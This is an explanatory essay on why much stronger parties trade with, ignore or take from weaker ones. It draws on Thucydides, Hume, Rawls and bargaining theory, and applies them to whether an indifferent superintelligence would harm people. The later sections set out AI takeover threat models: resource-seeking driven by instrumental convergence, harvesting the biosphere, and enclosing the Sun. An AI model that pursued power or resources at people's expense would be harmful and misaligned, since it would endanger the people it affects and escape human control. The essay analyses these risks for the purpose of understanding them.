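# Cooperation between parties of very unequal power, and why the strong may be indifferent to the weak

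## When the strong trade with, ignore or take from the weak

A party much stronger than another sometimes trades with it, sometimes ignores it and sometimes takes what it has. Philosophers, economists and biologists have all tried to explain when each happens. In 1751 David Hume held that people would owe no justice, strictly speaking, to creatures too weak to make their resentment felt. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) study the question because they expect the gap in power between AI and people to be wider than any that has separated human groups. Builders pour concrete over ant nests without hating the ants or negotiating with them, and these writers worry that an AI far more capable than people might treat people the same way.

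Such an AI is usually called a superintelligence. A page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines one as a system whose intellectual performance vastly exceeds any human's "across all relevant domains". The power gap between two parties is the difference in what each can do to the other or without the other.

### The argument in steps

1. Two parties bargain when each controls something that matters to the other: a benefit it can withhold, or a cost it can impose.
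2. As one party pulls ahead, it can get for itself more of what the other used to supply, and the other can do less to hurt it.
3. At a large enough gap, the weaker party has nothing the stronger needs from it and can do no damage worth avoiding. The stronger then has no reason to bargain.
4. Only concern for the weaker party would still hold the stronger back. If it has none, it has no reason to spare that party either.
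5. If the weaker party holds something useful, or merely stands in the way of it, the stronger takes it. The weaker comes to harm although nobody wished it any.

Thomas Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book on how states use the threat of force, tied bargaining to power in much these terms. Schelling wrote that in diplomacy each side has some control over what the other wants, and does better by compromising than by ignoring the other's wishes. But "with enough military force a country may not need to bargain." It can seize, expel or exterminate without consulting anyone's wishes, and such brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion hurts people in order to change what they do, so unlike brute force it works only if they are alive and paying attention. In Schelling's example, hunting down Comanches to exterminate them was brute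 force, and raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion.

Brute force, though, achieves only what requires no collaboration. An army can seize a field, but it cannot get the farmers to work it without giving them a reason, even if that reason is fear. So whether the stronger side can stop bargaining depends on what it wants as well as on how strong it is.

Leverage is the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to harm it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and AI as two parties dividing a stock of resources. People have only two sources of leverage in the model: what the AI would lose without their labour and institutions, and the damage they could do to it if bargaining failed. The damage is measured as a fraction of what the AI can produce, so the same damage counts for less as the AI grows more productive.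 Mohseni assumes rather than derives that both sources shrink as AI becomes more capable. This assumption is step 2 of the argument, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is true.

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party ends up with if they reach no agreement. This may differ from what the party had before the two met. A shopkeeper who pays a gang protection money prefers paying to having his shop burnt, so both sides prefer the deal to no deal, but he had nothing to pay before the gang arrived. A bargain can therefore be peaceful and acceptable to everyone and still leave the weaker party worse off than if it had never met the stronger. Mohseni makes the same point about people and AI.

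### Indifference, hostility and care

Indifference means giving another party's welfare no weight, positive or negative. Hostility means wanting the other party harmed or gone, either as an end in itself or because that party is a threat. Care means giving the other party's welfare some positive weight, however small, for its own sake.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of the danger in indifference: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". His point is that people are made of atoms the AI could use for something else. Nate Soares, who quotes the line in *But why would the AI kill us*, distinguishes this from another reason an AI might have for killing people, which is that they could build a second superintelligence that might be a problem for the first. An AI that killed people to prevent this would be hostile in the sense just given, even if it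 bore them no grudge. The distinction matters for leverage because the weak side's ability to do damage gives the strong side a reason to come to terms, but can also give it a reason to get rid of the weak.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals, loosely speaking, differ from what its makers intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so in practice much research is only about whether an AI behaves as intended. Mohseni likewise identifies an AI's preferences by what it reliably does, and makes no claim about its inner states.

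Whether an AI is misaligned and whether it cares about people are separate questions. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson uses "misalignment" to mean that an AI puts zero weight on human welfare, which is indifference. But an AI could fail to do what its makers intended and still care about people, or do exactly what a ruthless maker intended and be indifferent to everyone else.

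### Why an AI would want what people have

An indifferent party that wants nothing does no harm, so step 5 must include a reason for the AI to want things. AI researchers usually cite instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals call for the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI that only computes digits of pi. More hardware and energy would let it compute more digits, and the digits never end, so it could always use more of both. Anything that might switch the machine off is an obstacle. Thompson gives a simpler example of an AI told to clean a factory, which is more likely to succeed if it can amass the supplies it needs.

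An agent has the strongest reason to acquire resources when its goal is open-ended, meaning that more is always better. The pi machine has such a goal, but the factory cleaner may not, since another ton of detergent adds nothing once the floor is clean. Much therefore depends on which kind of goal a superintelligence would have, and that can't be determined from the thesis alone.

The evidence from existing systems is mixed. Thompson cites experiments in which even rudimentary AI systems pursued or showed an interest in power-seeking subgoals. *Institutional AI* cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of specification gaming (satisfying the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose) but no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking. It suggests the systems were not yet sophisticated enough. That may be right, but we would also expect to find no clear cases if the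 theory were wrong.

### Three kinds of power

"Power" covers at least three abilities, and the argument in its short form treats them as one.

Power to harm is the ability to damage or dispossess the other party, while power to produce is the ability to make things of value. The economist Kenneth Boulding made this distinction in his 1989 book *Three Faces of Power*. According to Gleditsch's *Reflections on Kenneth Boulding's Three Faces of Power*, Boulding linked destructive power with threats and productive power with exchange, and added integrative power, the ability to build solidarity through respect, legitimacy and love. Care fits under integrative power.

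Power to do without the other party is less obvious, because it is easy to think of power as something a person or a state simply has. The sociologist Richard Emerson objected to exactly that habit. Power belongs to a relation, Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued, and to say that X has power means nothing until one adds over whom. Emerson wrote the idea as an equation:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

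A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide or block, and falls as B finds other ways to get it. B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B. So if A finds another supplier, B loses power over A, but A's power over B stays the same.

A party often has one of these abilities without the others. Schelling observed in 1966 that the United States could destroy a large part of Russia but had almost no prospect of conquering it and using its economic assets, short of frightening the Russians into compliance. A hermit with a vegetable patch can do without the nearby town entirely but has no power to harm it. In Mohseni's model, an AI that would lose output without people has reason to pay them, however much more productive it is than they are. If it would lose 60 per cent of its output, an AI with no care for people would give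 up as much as 60 per cent of the resources to keep them working. If it would lose none, it would give up nothing for that purpose.

### A worked example

Suppose a weak party holds land worth 100 to a strong party and will sell it for 70. The strong party would gain 30 by buying the land. It could also fight for it.

If fighting costs 90, taking the land nets 10, and the strong side does better to trade. If fighting costs 5, taking the land nets 95, which is more than trade would bring. Only the cost of fighting differs between the two cases; the land, its owners and how much the strong side likes them are the same. The strong side buys the land when fighting would cost more than 70 and takes it when fighting would cost less.

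The asking price isn't fixed at 70. Owners who know they would lose a war that would cost the strong side little might accept much less. The strong side will pay up to what it would cost to take the land, which is 90 in the first case and 5 in the second. So trade may continue as the power gap widens, but on terms hardly better for the weak than robbery, as in the protection racket described earlier.

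The strong side can also ignore the weak. Suppose the land is worth only 3, the owners still want 70 for it, and fighting costs 5. Taking the land loses 2 and trade brings no gain, so the best choice is to ignore the owners, which nets 0. In general, let V be what the weak party's holdings are worth to the strong one, C the cost of taking them, and T the net gain from trade. Taking nets V − C, trading nets T, and ignoring nets 0. An indifferent party picks the largest, so it ignores the weak when V is less than C and T is not above zero.

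C includes casualties and also the energy, computing and attention spent on theft. Thompson points out that those resources could go to something else, so even a superintelligence would do better to ignore people than to steal next to nothing from them. Ignoring people in this sense means leaving alone what they have, which an indifferent party may not do. A factory owner who poisons a river takes something from the people downstream even without thinking about them, so Thompson counts pollution as a form of theft.

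Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, studied people who faced these three options. In the later nineteenth century, caravans of armed middlemen collected ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages in the interior of west central Africa. The middlemen controlled the supply of guns, and they could be gone with the loot before anyone caught them. In Leeson's basic model a caravan can stay home, trade or plunder. A village with full stores invites plunder, because for the stronger side stealing is cheaper than paying. A village that produces barely enough to live on is not worth the journey. Villagers who foresee this keep their stores low, and the caravans stay home. The strong ignore the weak in this outcome, but the weak pay for it by staying poor. (Real villages did trade with the caravans, and Leeson credits their practice of selling goods they had not yet gathered.)

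The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney applied a similar rule to land disputes between white settlers and Native Americans in their 1994 article *Raid or Trade?* According to *The American Conservative*, they argued that disputes were more likely to turn violent when fighting became easier, for instance because one side had better weapons, and more likely to end in a bargain when negotiating became easier. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article, treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, and warfare came to dominate as the frontier moved west. This shift is consistent with the rule, but the dates alone cannot show whether fighting had become easier or bargaining harder.

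If the strong side cares about the owners, it counts harm to them against taking the land. When the land is worth 100 and fighting costs 5, taking beats trade by 65, so the strong side would have to count that harm as more than 65 to change its choice. If the land were worth only 6 and trade yielded nothing, taking would beat ignoring by 1, and very slight concern for the owners would be enough to prevent it. Hostility has the opposite effect, and a hostile party might attack even when V − C is below zero.

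The strong party's power to harm, relative to the other side's defences, sets C. Its power to produce affects V, since it determines what the strong party can do with the land. Its power to do without the weak party lowers T. A party may not gain all three at once, so knowing only that it has become "more powerful" is not enough to predict whether it will trade with the weak party, take from it or ignore it.

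### Five views

Writers on the subject disagree about which of these quantities change as the gap grows, and about whether the strong side would be indifferent at all. They hold five main views:

- Cooperation needs rough equality, because parties keep to fair terms only with those who can help or hurt them.
- Indifference kills, because a superintelligence could take what people have at almost no cost and would have a use for it.
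- Trade pays across any gap in ability, because even a party that is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others (the principle of comparative advantage).
- Self-interest or law restrains the strong, because plunder today destroys what they could collect tomorrow, or because they need rules among themselves that protect the weak as well.
- A little care is enough, because a party that has become vastly rich can spare the weak for a tiny part of what it owns.

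## The view that cooperation requires rough equality of power

The view that cooperation requires rough equality of power is the oldest of the five. In 416 BC, during a long war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral. The Athenian envoys told the island's leaders to submit or face destruction, and refused to discuss right and wrong. In the *Melian Dialogue*, Thucydides has them say that, for anyone realistic, "the standard of justice depends on the equality of power to compel". The weak, they add, must put up with whatever the strong are able to do.

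Since the Athenians refused to discuss justice, the Melians appealed to Athenian interests. They argued that Athens might fall one day and would then benefit from a custom of treating the defeated fairly. They also warned that an attack would turn every other neutral city into an enemy. The Athenians were more worried about their own subjects, who would take an independent Melos as a sign that Athens was weak. They preferred collecting tribute from the Melians to destroying them, so they offered to let them keep their land if they paid. The Melians refused. They surrendered after a siege, and the Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery and sent settlers to the island.

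Athens had interests at stake in Melos, unlike a builder who is indifferent to ants. It wanted the tribute, and Melian independence did it some harm. It could even offer Melos a deal, but it was so much stronger that it did not need to offer a fair one.

The Athenian remark about justice can be a claim about motives, that the strong will not keep fair terms with people who cannot force them to, or a claim about duties, that the strong do nothing unjust when they refuse. You can accept either claim and reject the other. For example, someone may expect bullies to rob small children whenever they can get away with it, and still think it unjust. The philosophers who took up the Athenian idea did not always distinguish the two claims.

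### Hobbes on why people are equal enough

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that nature makes people roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mind, because prudence comes from experience. As evidence, he noted that everyone seems content with his own share of wisdom.

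This equality leads to war before it leads to cooperation. Two people who want the same thing each have a reasonable hope of getting it, so they become enemies. Each knows that the other may attack, so the safest course is to attack first. But nobody can be secure in such a war, "how strong or wise soever he be", which gives everyone a reason to make peace. Each should give up the right to take whatever he likes, but only if the others do too, since otherwise he would make himself prey. Hobbes relied on a government strong enough to overawe everyone to keep this peace.

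In a later chapter of the book, Hobbes argues that people gave up their natural right to rule over everybody else only because they could not enforce it. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up, and would by nature have ruled the rest. Hobbes was explaining God's right to afflict the innocent Job, which he thought came from God's power rather than from God's having created people or from any sin of Job's. So he accepted the claim about duties as well as the claim about motives, at least for a power that nobody can resist.

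### Hume's weak creatures

A century later, Hume reached a similar conclusion about justice but a different one about how the strong should behave. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his second *Enquiry*, he argued that the rules of justice, chiefly those about property and promises, exist because they are useful. To show this, he imagined changing the conditions of human life one at a time and asked whether the rules would survive.

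If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody claims to own the air. People wouldn't need property either if they cared about strangers as much as about themselves. After a shipwreck, survivors seize whatever will keep them alive, and we don't call it a crime. Rules of property are useful in the ordinary situation between these extremes, where goods are limited but work can increase them, and where people favour themselves but can see the advantage of restraint.

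Hume next varied the balance of power by imagining creatures living among us who could reason, but who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could not resist us at all. However badly we provoked them, they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". They would have to give us whatever we coveted immediately. They would hold their possessions only by our permission, so they would have no property in the proper sense. We would simply command them and be obeyed, and Hume would not call that a society, since a society "supposes a degree of equality". Using our power over them would never cause us any inconvenience, so rules restraining it would be useless and would never come about.

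Such rules may be useless to the strong, but the creatures would find them very useful. Elsewhere in the section Hume measures usefulness by the good of the public, but here he counts only the convenience of the strong. He could answer that the creatures are not part of that public, but that is the point in dispute. His argument is more convincing as an account of how rules of justice begin. If they develop among people who each gain when everyone shows restraint, the strong would have no reason to start such a practice with creatures whose restraint is worth nothing to them. This supports the claim about motives, but it does not show that the strong owe the creatures no justice.

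Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, pointed to another gap. Children have rights under rules that adults agree on, even though they have no part in making those rules. So a convention can protect those who are too weak to be a party to it. Baier's charitable reading is that the weak cannot depend on the strong to make rules that cover them.

Hume held that "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat the creatures gently, although the laws of justice would not. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, argues that Hume meant this as an obligation, not as optional kindness. In his earlier *Treatise*, Hume had written that a rich man has a moral obligation to give the needy part of what he can spare, and that a father has a duty to look after his children. Sugden takes these duties to be as binding as the duty to repay a debt, though the feelings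 behind them differ. People care for their children out of natural affection, whereas they come to approve of repaying a debt to a miser only because they see the value of the general rule.

The creatures could thus have a strong moral claim on us that we had no selfish reason to honour. Hume says our compassion and kindness would be the only check on our will. That may be some comfort if the strong are human, but much less if they lack compassion, as an AI might.

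### Animals, colonised peoples and women

Hume thought the relation between people and animals was plainly of this kind, but he was more careful about the peoples whom Europeans had colonised. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over "barbarous Indians" had "tempted us to imagine" that the same relation held between Europeans and these peoples, and that Europeans had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The word "imagine" suggests that he thought they were wrong. Sugden notes that Hume never explains why the Europeans' conduct was unjust as well as inhumane.

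One answer Hume's theory allows is that the Europeans misjudged the gap in power, since the colonised could resist and make their resentment felt. This answer is uncomfortable because it implies that if the gap had been wide enough, the same conduct would have been cruel but not unjust.

Hume's remaining case was women. He wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, and had the bodily force to keep them there as long as the men stayed united. But he thought women could usually "break the confederacy" by charm and persuasion, and so share in the rights of society. According to Baier, thinking about men and women led Hume to add rough equality to his conditions for justice. The *Treatise* had listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness.

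Hume's example of women also weakens the condition of rough equality that it was meant to illustrate. The women win over individual men without becoming as strong as men, and the men's combined force then no longer counts against them. They get better terms because the strong side consists of many people with attachments of their own, an opportunity the weak would not have with a single strong party.

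In the same section, Hume also imagined people who each had every faculty needed to survive and even to reproduce alone. He thought such solitary beings would be as incapable of justice as of conversation, because forbearance towards others would serve no purpose. The reason is their independence, not weakness. Emerson treated this power to do without the other party as the reverse of dependence. The weak creatures, by contrast, might be very useful to their masters, and Hume seems to have assumed that the masters could get whatever the creatures could supply by ordering them about. But where work needs willing collaboration, as in Schelling's case of the farmers and their field, the masters would have to offer something in return, even to creatures that could never hurt them.

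Hume also describes how the rules of justice spread from a single family to families that join together, and then to separate societies that deal with one another "for mutual convenience and advantage". On this account, outsiders come under the rules through regular dealings that benefit both sides, and such dealings can develop between parties of quite different strength.

### The circumstances of justice

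The American philosopher John Rawls made rough equality part of the standard modern account. In *Justice as Fairness* (1958), he imagined self-interested people agreeing on principles for judging complaints about their institutions. He assumed they were "sufficiently equal in power and ability" that in normal circumstances none could dominate the others. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), this became one of the "circumstances of justice", which the Seven Pillars Institute's *Justice, Circumstances of* describes as the normal conditions under which cooperation is possible and necessary. *The Circumstances of Justice* (2005), a set of notes on the book, lists a shared territory, roughly similar powers of body and mind, vulnerability to attack and moderate scarcity.

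Rawls traced the idea of justice as a truce between equals back through Hume and Hobbes to the Melian debate and Plato's *Republic*. But he did not want the terms of justice to follow the balance of power, and he explained why with an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke plays the piano, in rooms where each can hear the other. If they reach no agreement, both will play at once. Luke would rather have silence, while Matthew prefers the noise. Luke therefore has more to lose without an agreement, and Braithwaite's analysis gave Matthew 26 evenings of play for every 17 of Luke's.

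Rawls changed the example so that Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays his violin. Luke then has nothing to bargain with, and by the same method it would be "fair" for Matthew to drum whenever he liked. Rawls objected, "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness". He did not dispute the method as a prediction of what two egoists would do.

Rawls's remedy was to make the parties commit to general principles before they know the situations in which these will apply, so that nobody can tailor the principles to his own advantage. People usually raise questions of justice when they are roughly equal in power, and the advance commitment keeps any remaining differences in strength from deciding the answer. But a party with overwhelming power could do better for itself by refusing the commitment, so its reasons for accepting would have to be moral.

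In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to build a morality without starting from moral reasons. He asked which constraints rational, self-interested people would accept because each does better if all accept them. He accepted that such a morality leaves out those who have nothing to offer. In a passage that Sugden quotes, Gauthier writes that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". To readers who found this intuitively wrong, he replied that such intuitions could carry little weight if morality was to rest on rational choice.

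*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) quotes the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's reason for the exclusion, which is that these beings offer able-bodied adults no benefit beyond what the adults can get unilaterally. A party may therefore own something valuable and still fall outside the agreement, if the strong can take it without asking. The landowners in the earlier example, whose land was worth 100 to the strong side, would be outside if the strong side could take the land at no loss to itself.

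Gauthier did not let the strong open the bargaining with a threat of plunder, because his parties already respect certain property rights when they start. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) quotes the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf's objection that this brings in a large part of morality before the bargaining has begun. Without those rights, a weak owner's disagreement point is whatever the strong would leave after robbing him.

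### The vulnerability objection

Critics reply that a theory that leaves out the powerless is not a theory of justice. Infants, the very ill and people with severe permanent disabilities may need more from others than they can ever contribute. If justice consists of rules for the mutual advantage of contributors, they seem to be owed nothing. Yet most people think that if justice requires anything, it requires that nobody starve because of a disability. Eriksson associates this vulnerability objection with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, among others. Eriksson also distinguishes between people who have nothing to add to what others produce and people who pose no threat to others, and notes that someone vulnerable in both ways has no leverage.

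Some defenders of mutual advantage answer, following Hume, that we owe the weak help as a duty of humanity rather than of justice. Sugden agrees, and doubts that much depends on the word "justice". The word may matter little if everyone performs both kinds of duty. But Hume bases duties of humanity on sympathy, so the weak are badly placed if the strong feel none.

Pack and Schliesser (2006), in *Smith's Humean Criticism of Hume's Account of the Origin of Justice*, explain that Adam Smith thought Hume had made too much of usefulness and too little of resentment. Smith observed that even thoughtless people hate injustice and enjoy seeing it punished, although few of them have considered whether society needs justice. If so, a victim need not be able to strike back, because bystanders may resent the wrong on his behalf, though they must still be strong enough to make the wrongdoer care.

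Others have looked for contributions that the theory overlooks. Disability depends partly on surroundings, so someone who cannot walk is less disabled where there are ramps. People who are helpless in one respect may excel in another, as the physicist Stephen Hawking did. Some philosophers suggest that even the most dependent people contribute trust or affection, or at least refrain from breaking the law. Eriksson grants that such arguments extend the theory to more people, but not to everyone. Self-interested people would build ramps only if the extra contributions were worth more to them than the ramps cost. They also gain nothing by rewarding someone for obeying the law if that person could do no damage by breaking it.

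### Vanderschraaf's reply

Vanderschraaf addressed the objection in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) and developed his answer in a book, *Strategic Justice* (2019). He tried to show that purely self-interested people could protect those who cannot contribute, because anyone may be unable to contribute at some time.

As Eriksson describes the model, people meet in pairs over many rounds, with a new partner each time. Each person gets one of three roles at random. A provider produces a good and decides how to divide it. An active recipient can accept the offered share or reject it, and rejection destroys the good for both. An inactive recipient can only take what the provider gives. Since nobody always provides, everyone can be better off if providers give half to every recipient, including the inactive ones.

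A provider might still be tempted to keep everything when the recipient can't object. The weak recipient has no power to punish this, so other people do it, based on the provider's reputation. Anyone who offers an innocent person less than half becomes guilty. Providers then give the guilty person nothing, and active recipients reject any offer the guilty person makes, however generous.

How often must you be weak for this to pay? Eriksson reports Vanderschraaf's figure for an unlucky person whose partners are always inactive when it is his turn to provide. He still gains from a rule of sharing with everyone if he is himself inactive more than 0.2929 of the time. The figure is easy to reproduce. Let a whole good be worth 1, and let value grow with the square root of the share, so that half a good is worth about 0.71. Giving half away then costs a provider 0.29, and receiving half is worth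 0.71 to someone who would otherwise have nothing. If a person is inactive for a fraction p of the rounds and provides in the rest, sharing pays when

0.71p > 0.29(1 − p)

which holds when p is above roughly 0.29. The sum works because the first half of a good is worth more than the second half. For the same reason, people buy insurance.

Sugden gives a simpler version, based on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker fell sick, his workmates took up a collection for him. A worker who failed to contribute when he was supposed to lost his good standing, and with it his claim to help. The custom remains stable if we add a few workers who can never pay and count them as always in good standing, because each able worker still does best to pay once everyone expects everyone else to follow the custom.

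### A strong party that will never be weak

If a party will never be inactive, p = 0 and the left side of the inequality is zero. Such a party loses 0.29 each time it shares with someone helpless and gets nothing in return, so the reply from insurance gives it no reason to share.

Eriksson reaches much the same result by starting from the weak. Suppose that some people are always inactive and that everyone can tell who they are. The others do well by sharing with everyone, but they do better by excluding the inactive, because fewer people then divide the same total. With suitable punishments, self-interested people can maintain almost any practice, but Eriksson asks why they would choose one that makes them all poorer. If Vanderschraaf stipulates that only those who can contribute must do so, then he too has introduced a moral assumption, as he accused Gauthier of doing.

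Critics might say that a system of mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, does not guarantee their protection, or probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's model refutes the first claim. Van Schoelandt concedes that there can be no guarantee, but argues that a guarantee is too much to ask. A wide and permanent power gap does make protection less likely, because it removes the chance of changing places on which the model depends.

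The weak could still gain protection in other ways. Sugden suggests that a practice that began among equals might spread to the helpless, because people extend rules beyond the cases that gave rise to them, or because leaving the helpless out would be inhumane. Eriksson thinks that evolution may have given people a general readiness to share because distinguishing the permanently weak from the temporarily weak was not worth the effort. Both suggestions describe the psychology of creatures who have lived among rough equals, and a strong party without that history need not share that psychology.

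A strong party also can't always be sure that it will never be weak. The Melians' warning that Athens might fall one day was an early form of Vanderschraaf's argument. The Athenians dismissed it, and twelve years later they surrendered to Sparta. A party that sees even a modest chance of such a reversal has some reason to uphold rules that protect the defeated, if it also expects the next victor to follow them. A party that is confident no reversal will come has no such reason, even if its confidence is unjustified.

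The claim about motives therefore holds only if the strong party cares about nothing but its own ends, has nothing to fear from the weak or their potential allies, can get what it wants without the consent of the weak, and never expects to be in their place. Otherwise, some cooperation can survive considerable inequality, as Athens's offer to accept tribute shows, though the terms may be harsh. Rough equality is needed more for fair terms than for cooperation itself.

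The claim about duties is much weaker because it assumes that justice is only a bargain among those who can benefit or harm one another, and the vulnerability objection is a good reason to doubt that. But showing that the strong owe the weak justice does not give the strong a motive to provide it. A lack of motive to bargain also does not mean that the strong will attack. Hume's creatures, for example, had to give up only what their masters wanted.

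## Whether an indifferent AI would destroy people or leave them alone

Hume's masters took only what they wanted from the creatures, so the creatures' fate depended on how much the masters wanted. People would be in the same position with an indifferent superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect it to want everything within reach, including what people need to stay alive. Others expect it to want little that people have, and to notice them about as much as people notice plankton.

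### From atoms to orangutans

The line about atoms comes from Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that he had sent in draft to several mailing lists in June 2006. The line is close to literal in context, because it follows a passage about molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with such machines would not need robot armies or blackmail, because it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, and that people would survive only if the AI took them into account when choosing the new arrangement.

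Later versions of the argument depend less on the atoms in people's bodies. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) dismissed resentful robots as science fiction. They saw the danger in people's need for scarce resources, and imagined AIs harvesting all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. Yudkowsky also put the argument in terms of opportunity cost. In the version that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes and replies to, an AI that wants only paperclips doesn't hate you, but by leaving you alive it gives up the paperclips it could have made from you.

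*The Problem*, a 2025 position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares heads, distinguishes three ways an AI might kill everyone. It might use up the air, water and sunlight that people need, or remove people as rivals. It might also build so fast that waste and heat made the planet uninhabitable, which would kill people even if the AI had no use for their atoms and did not consider them a threat.

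Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to orangutans in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Most of us bear orangutans no ill will and would rather they flourished, but we clear their forests because we want the land. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people "tend to die as a side effect".

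### The sunlight argument

A common objection is that the solar system is enormous, so an AI could take the rest of it and leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky answered this in September 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Suppose AIs surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures all its light. A gap that let the Earth keep its sunlight would cost them the share of the Sun's output that the Earth intercepts. The Earth's radius r is about 6.4 million metres and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so the share is

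πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion comes to about $77. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but he won't send it to you for that reason. He would need to want something that the money could achieve. In the same way, Yudkowsky argues, the smallness of a cost gives an AI no reason to pay it.

In the terms used earlier, an indifferent AI compares V, what the sunlight is worth to it, with C, what it must give up to take it. Its total wealth doesn't affect the comparison. Soares makes the same point about living things in *But why would the AI kill us*. Harvesting the biosphere is worthwhile to the AI if it yields more energy than it uses, and the AI can harvest the Sun as well.

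Soares guesses, from a calculation he made years earlier, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that square metre. By that estimate, burning everything alive on Earth would yield about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, which is less than half a thousandth of a second of the Sun's full output. An AI might not think that energy worth much trouble, let alone a fight. But a complete shell around the Sun cuts off the Earth's sunlight unless the builder deliberately leaves a gap, so sparing people takes extra effort.

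Readers objected that Arnault does give money away, about $100 million by one commenter's estimate. Another pointed out that giving $77 to everybody would take a very large part of his fortune (it would take over $600 billion, more than he has), whereas an AI would only have to spare one Earth. Yudkowsky answers that the analogy covers only giving that serves none of the giver's goals. This refutes the idea that people are safe because the solar system is large. It leaves open whether an AI would have some interest in people, and Yudkowsky's own figures imply that acting on such an interest could take very little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

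### People and plankton

An essay on the EA Forum defends the opposite prediction, that an indifferent AI would leave people alone. It argues that parties with conflicting goals seldom destroy one another, and that the usual outcomes are mutualism, avoidance and indifference. People and their gut bacteria both gain from living together. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but avoiding each other takes less effort than fighting. People mostly don't notice plankton, and if plankton could think, they would be foolish to organise their lives around the fear of people. An AI devoted to making art, or to exhaustively mastering the board game Go, might affect people no more than people affect plankton.

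Some object that a superintelligence would be far more capable than people are. The author replies that greater ability makes extermination easier, but makes avoidance and cooperation easier too. If people could kill whole schools of jellyfish with a burst of electromagnetic energy, divers could probably also use it on just the few they met, and would not need to kill the rest. Ability alone therefore doesn't determine which option is easiest. The author concludes that, without other information, we should expect an AI to treat us much as stronger parties have treated weaker ones before.

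This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers extermination from power alone. But the fact that people ignore most species does not show that people would be safe, partly because "indifference" has two meanings here. In the essay it means paying no attention, while Yudkowsky uses it to mean giving no weight. A developer who surveys a wood, counts the trees and fells them has studied the animals' home closely but gives the animals no weight. The author accepts that people have destroyed many rainforest species in this way, as collateral damage.

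The essay also counts the wrong cases. People leave most plankton alone largely because they don't want to build in the open sea. To predict what would happen to us, we should look at weak parties whose land or energy the strong wanted, which excludes most ocean life. We live on dry land, close to fresh water and power lines, where an AI's first data centres and factories would also be.

A more capable party finds uses for more things, so the benefit of taking them (V) rises while the cost (C) falls. For most of history people could do nothing with oil under the seabed, and now they drill for it. The past restraint of less capable parties is therefore a poor guide to how a more capable one will act.

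The author calls our relations with mosquitoes non-catastrophic because mosquitoes as a class survive even though we kill a great many of them. By that standard, humanity could lose most of its members without it counting as a catastrophe.

MIRI argues that not knowing how things will turn out doesn't make the odds good. A lottery ticket will either win or lose, but that doesn't make the chance of winning 50 per cent. MIRI also claims that most of the possible outcomes are bad for humanity, which needs a separate argument about what AIs would want.

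### How much would be enough?

Most of the disagreement is about whether a finite amount of resources would satisfy an AI completely. If so, it loses nothing by leaving a gap in the shell once it has that much, but if its goal is open-ended, every gap leaves it with fewer resources to pursue that goal.

A limited task can still produce an open-ended goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) retells an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI asked to prove one mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computers to maximise its chance of success. Even after the AI finds a proof, it can always check it again. If each check halves the remaining chance of an error, that chance never reaches zero, so an AI that wants the highest possible probability of success always has a reason to continue. It would eventually stop if it wanted only to be 99.9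 per cent sure.

The essay's example of Go has the same problem. The game has more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An AI trying to master Go by examining every position could never have enough hardware, but today's hardware would be enough for one trying only to beat every human player.

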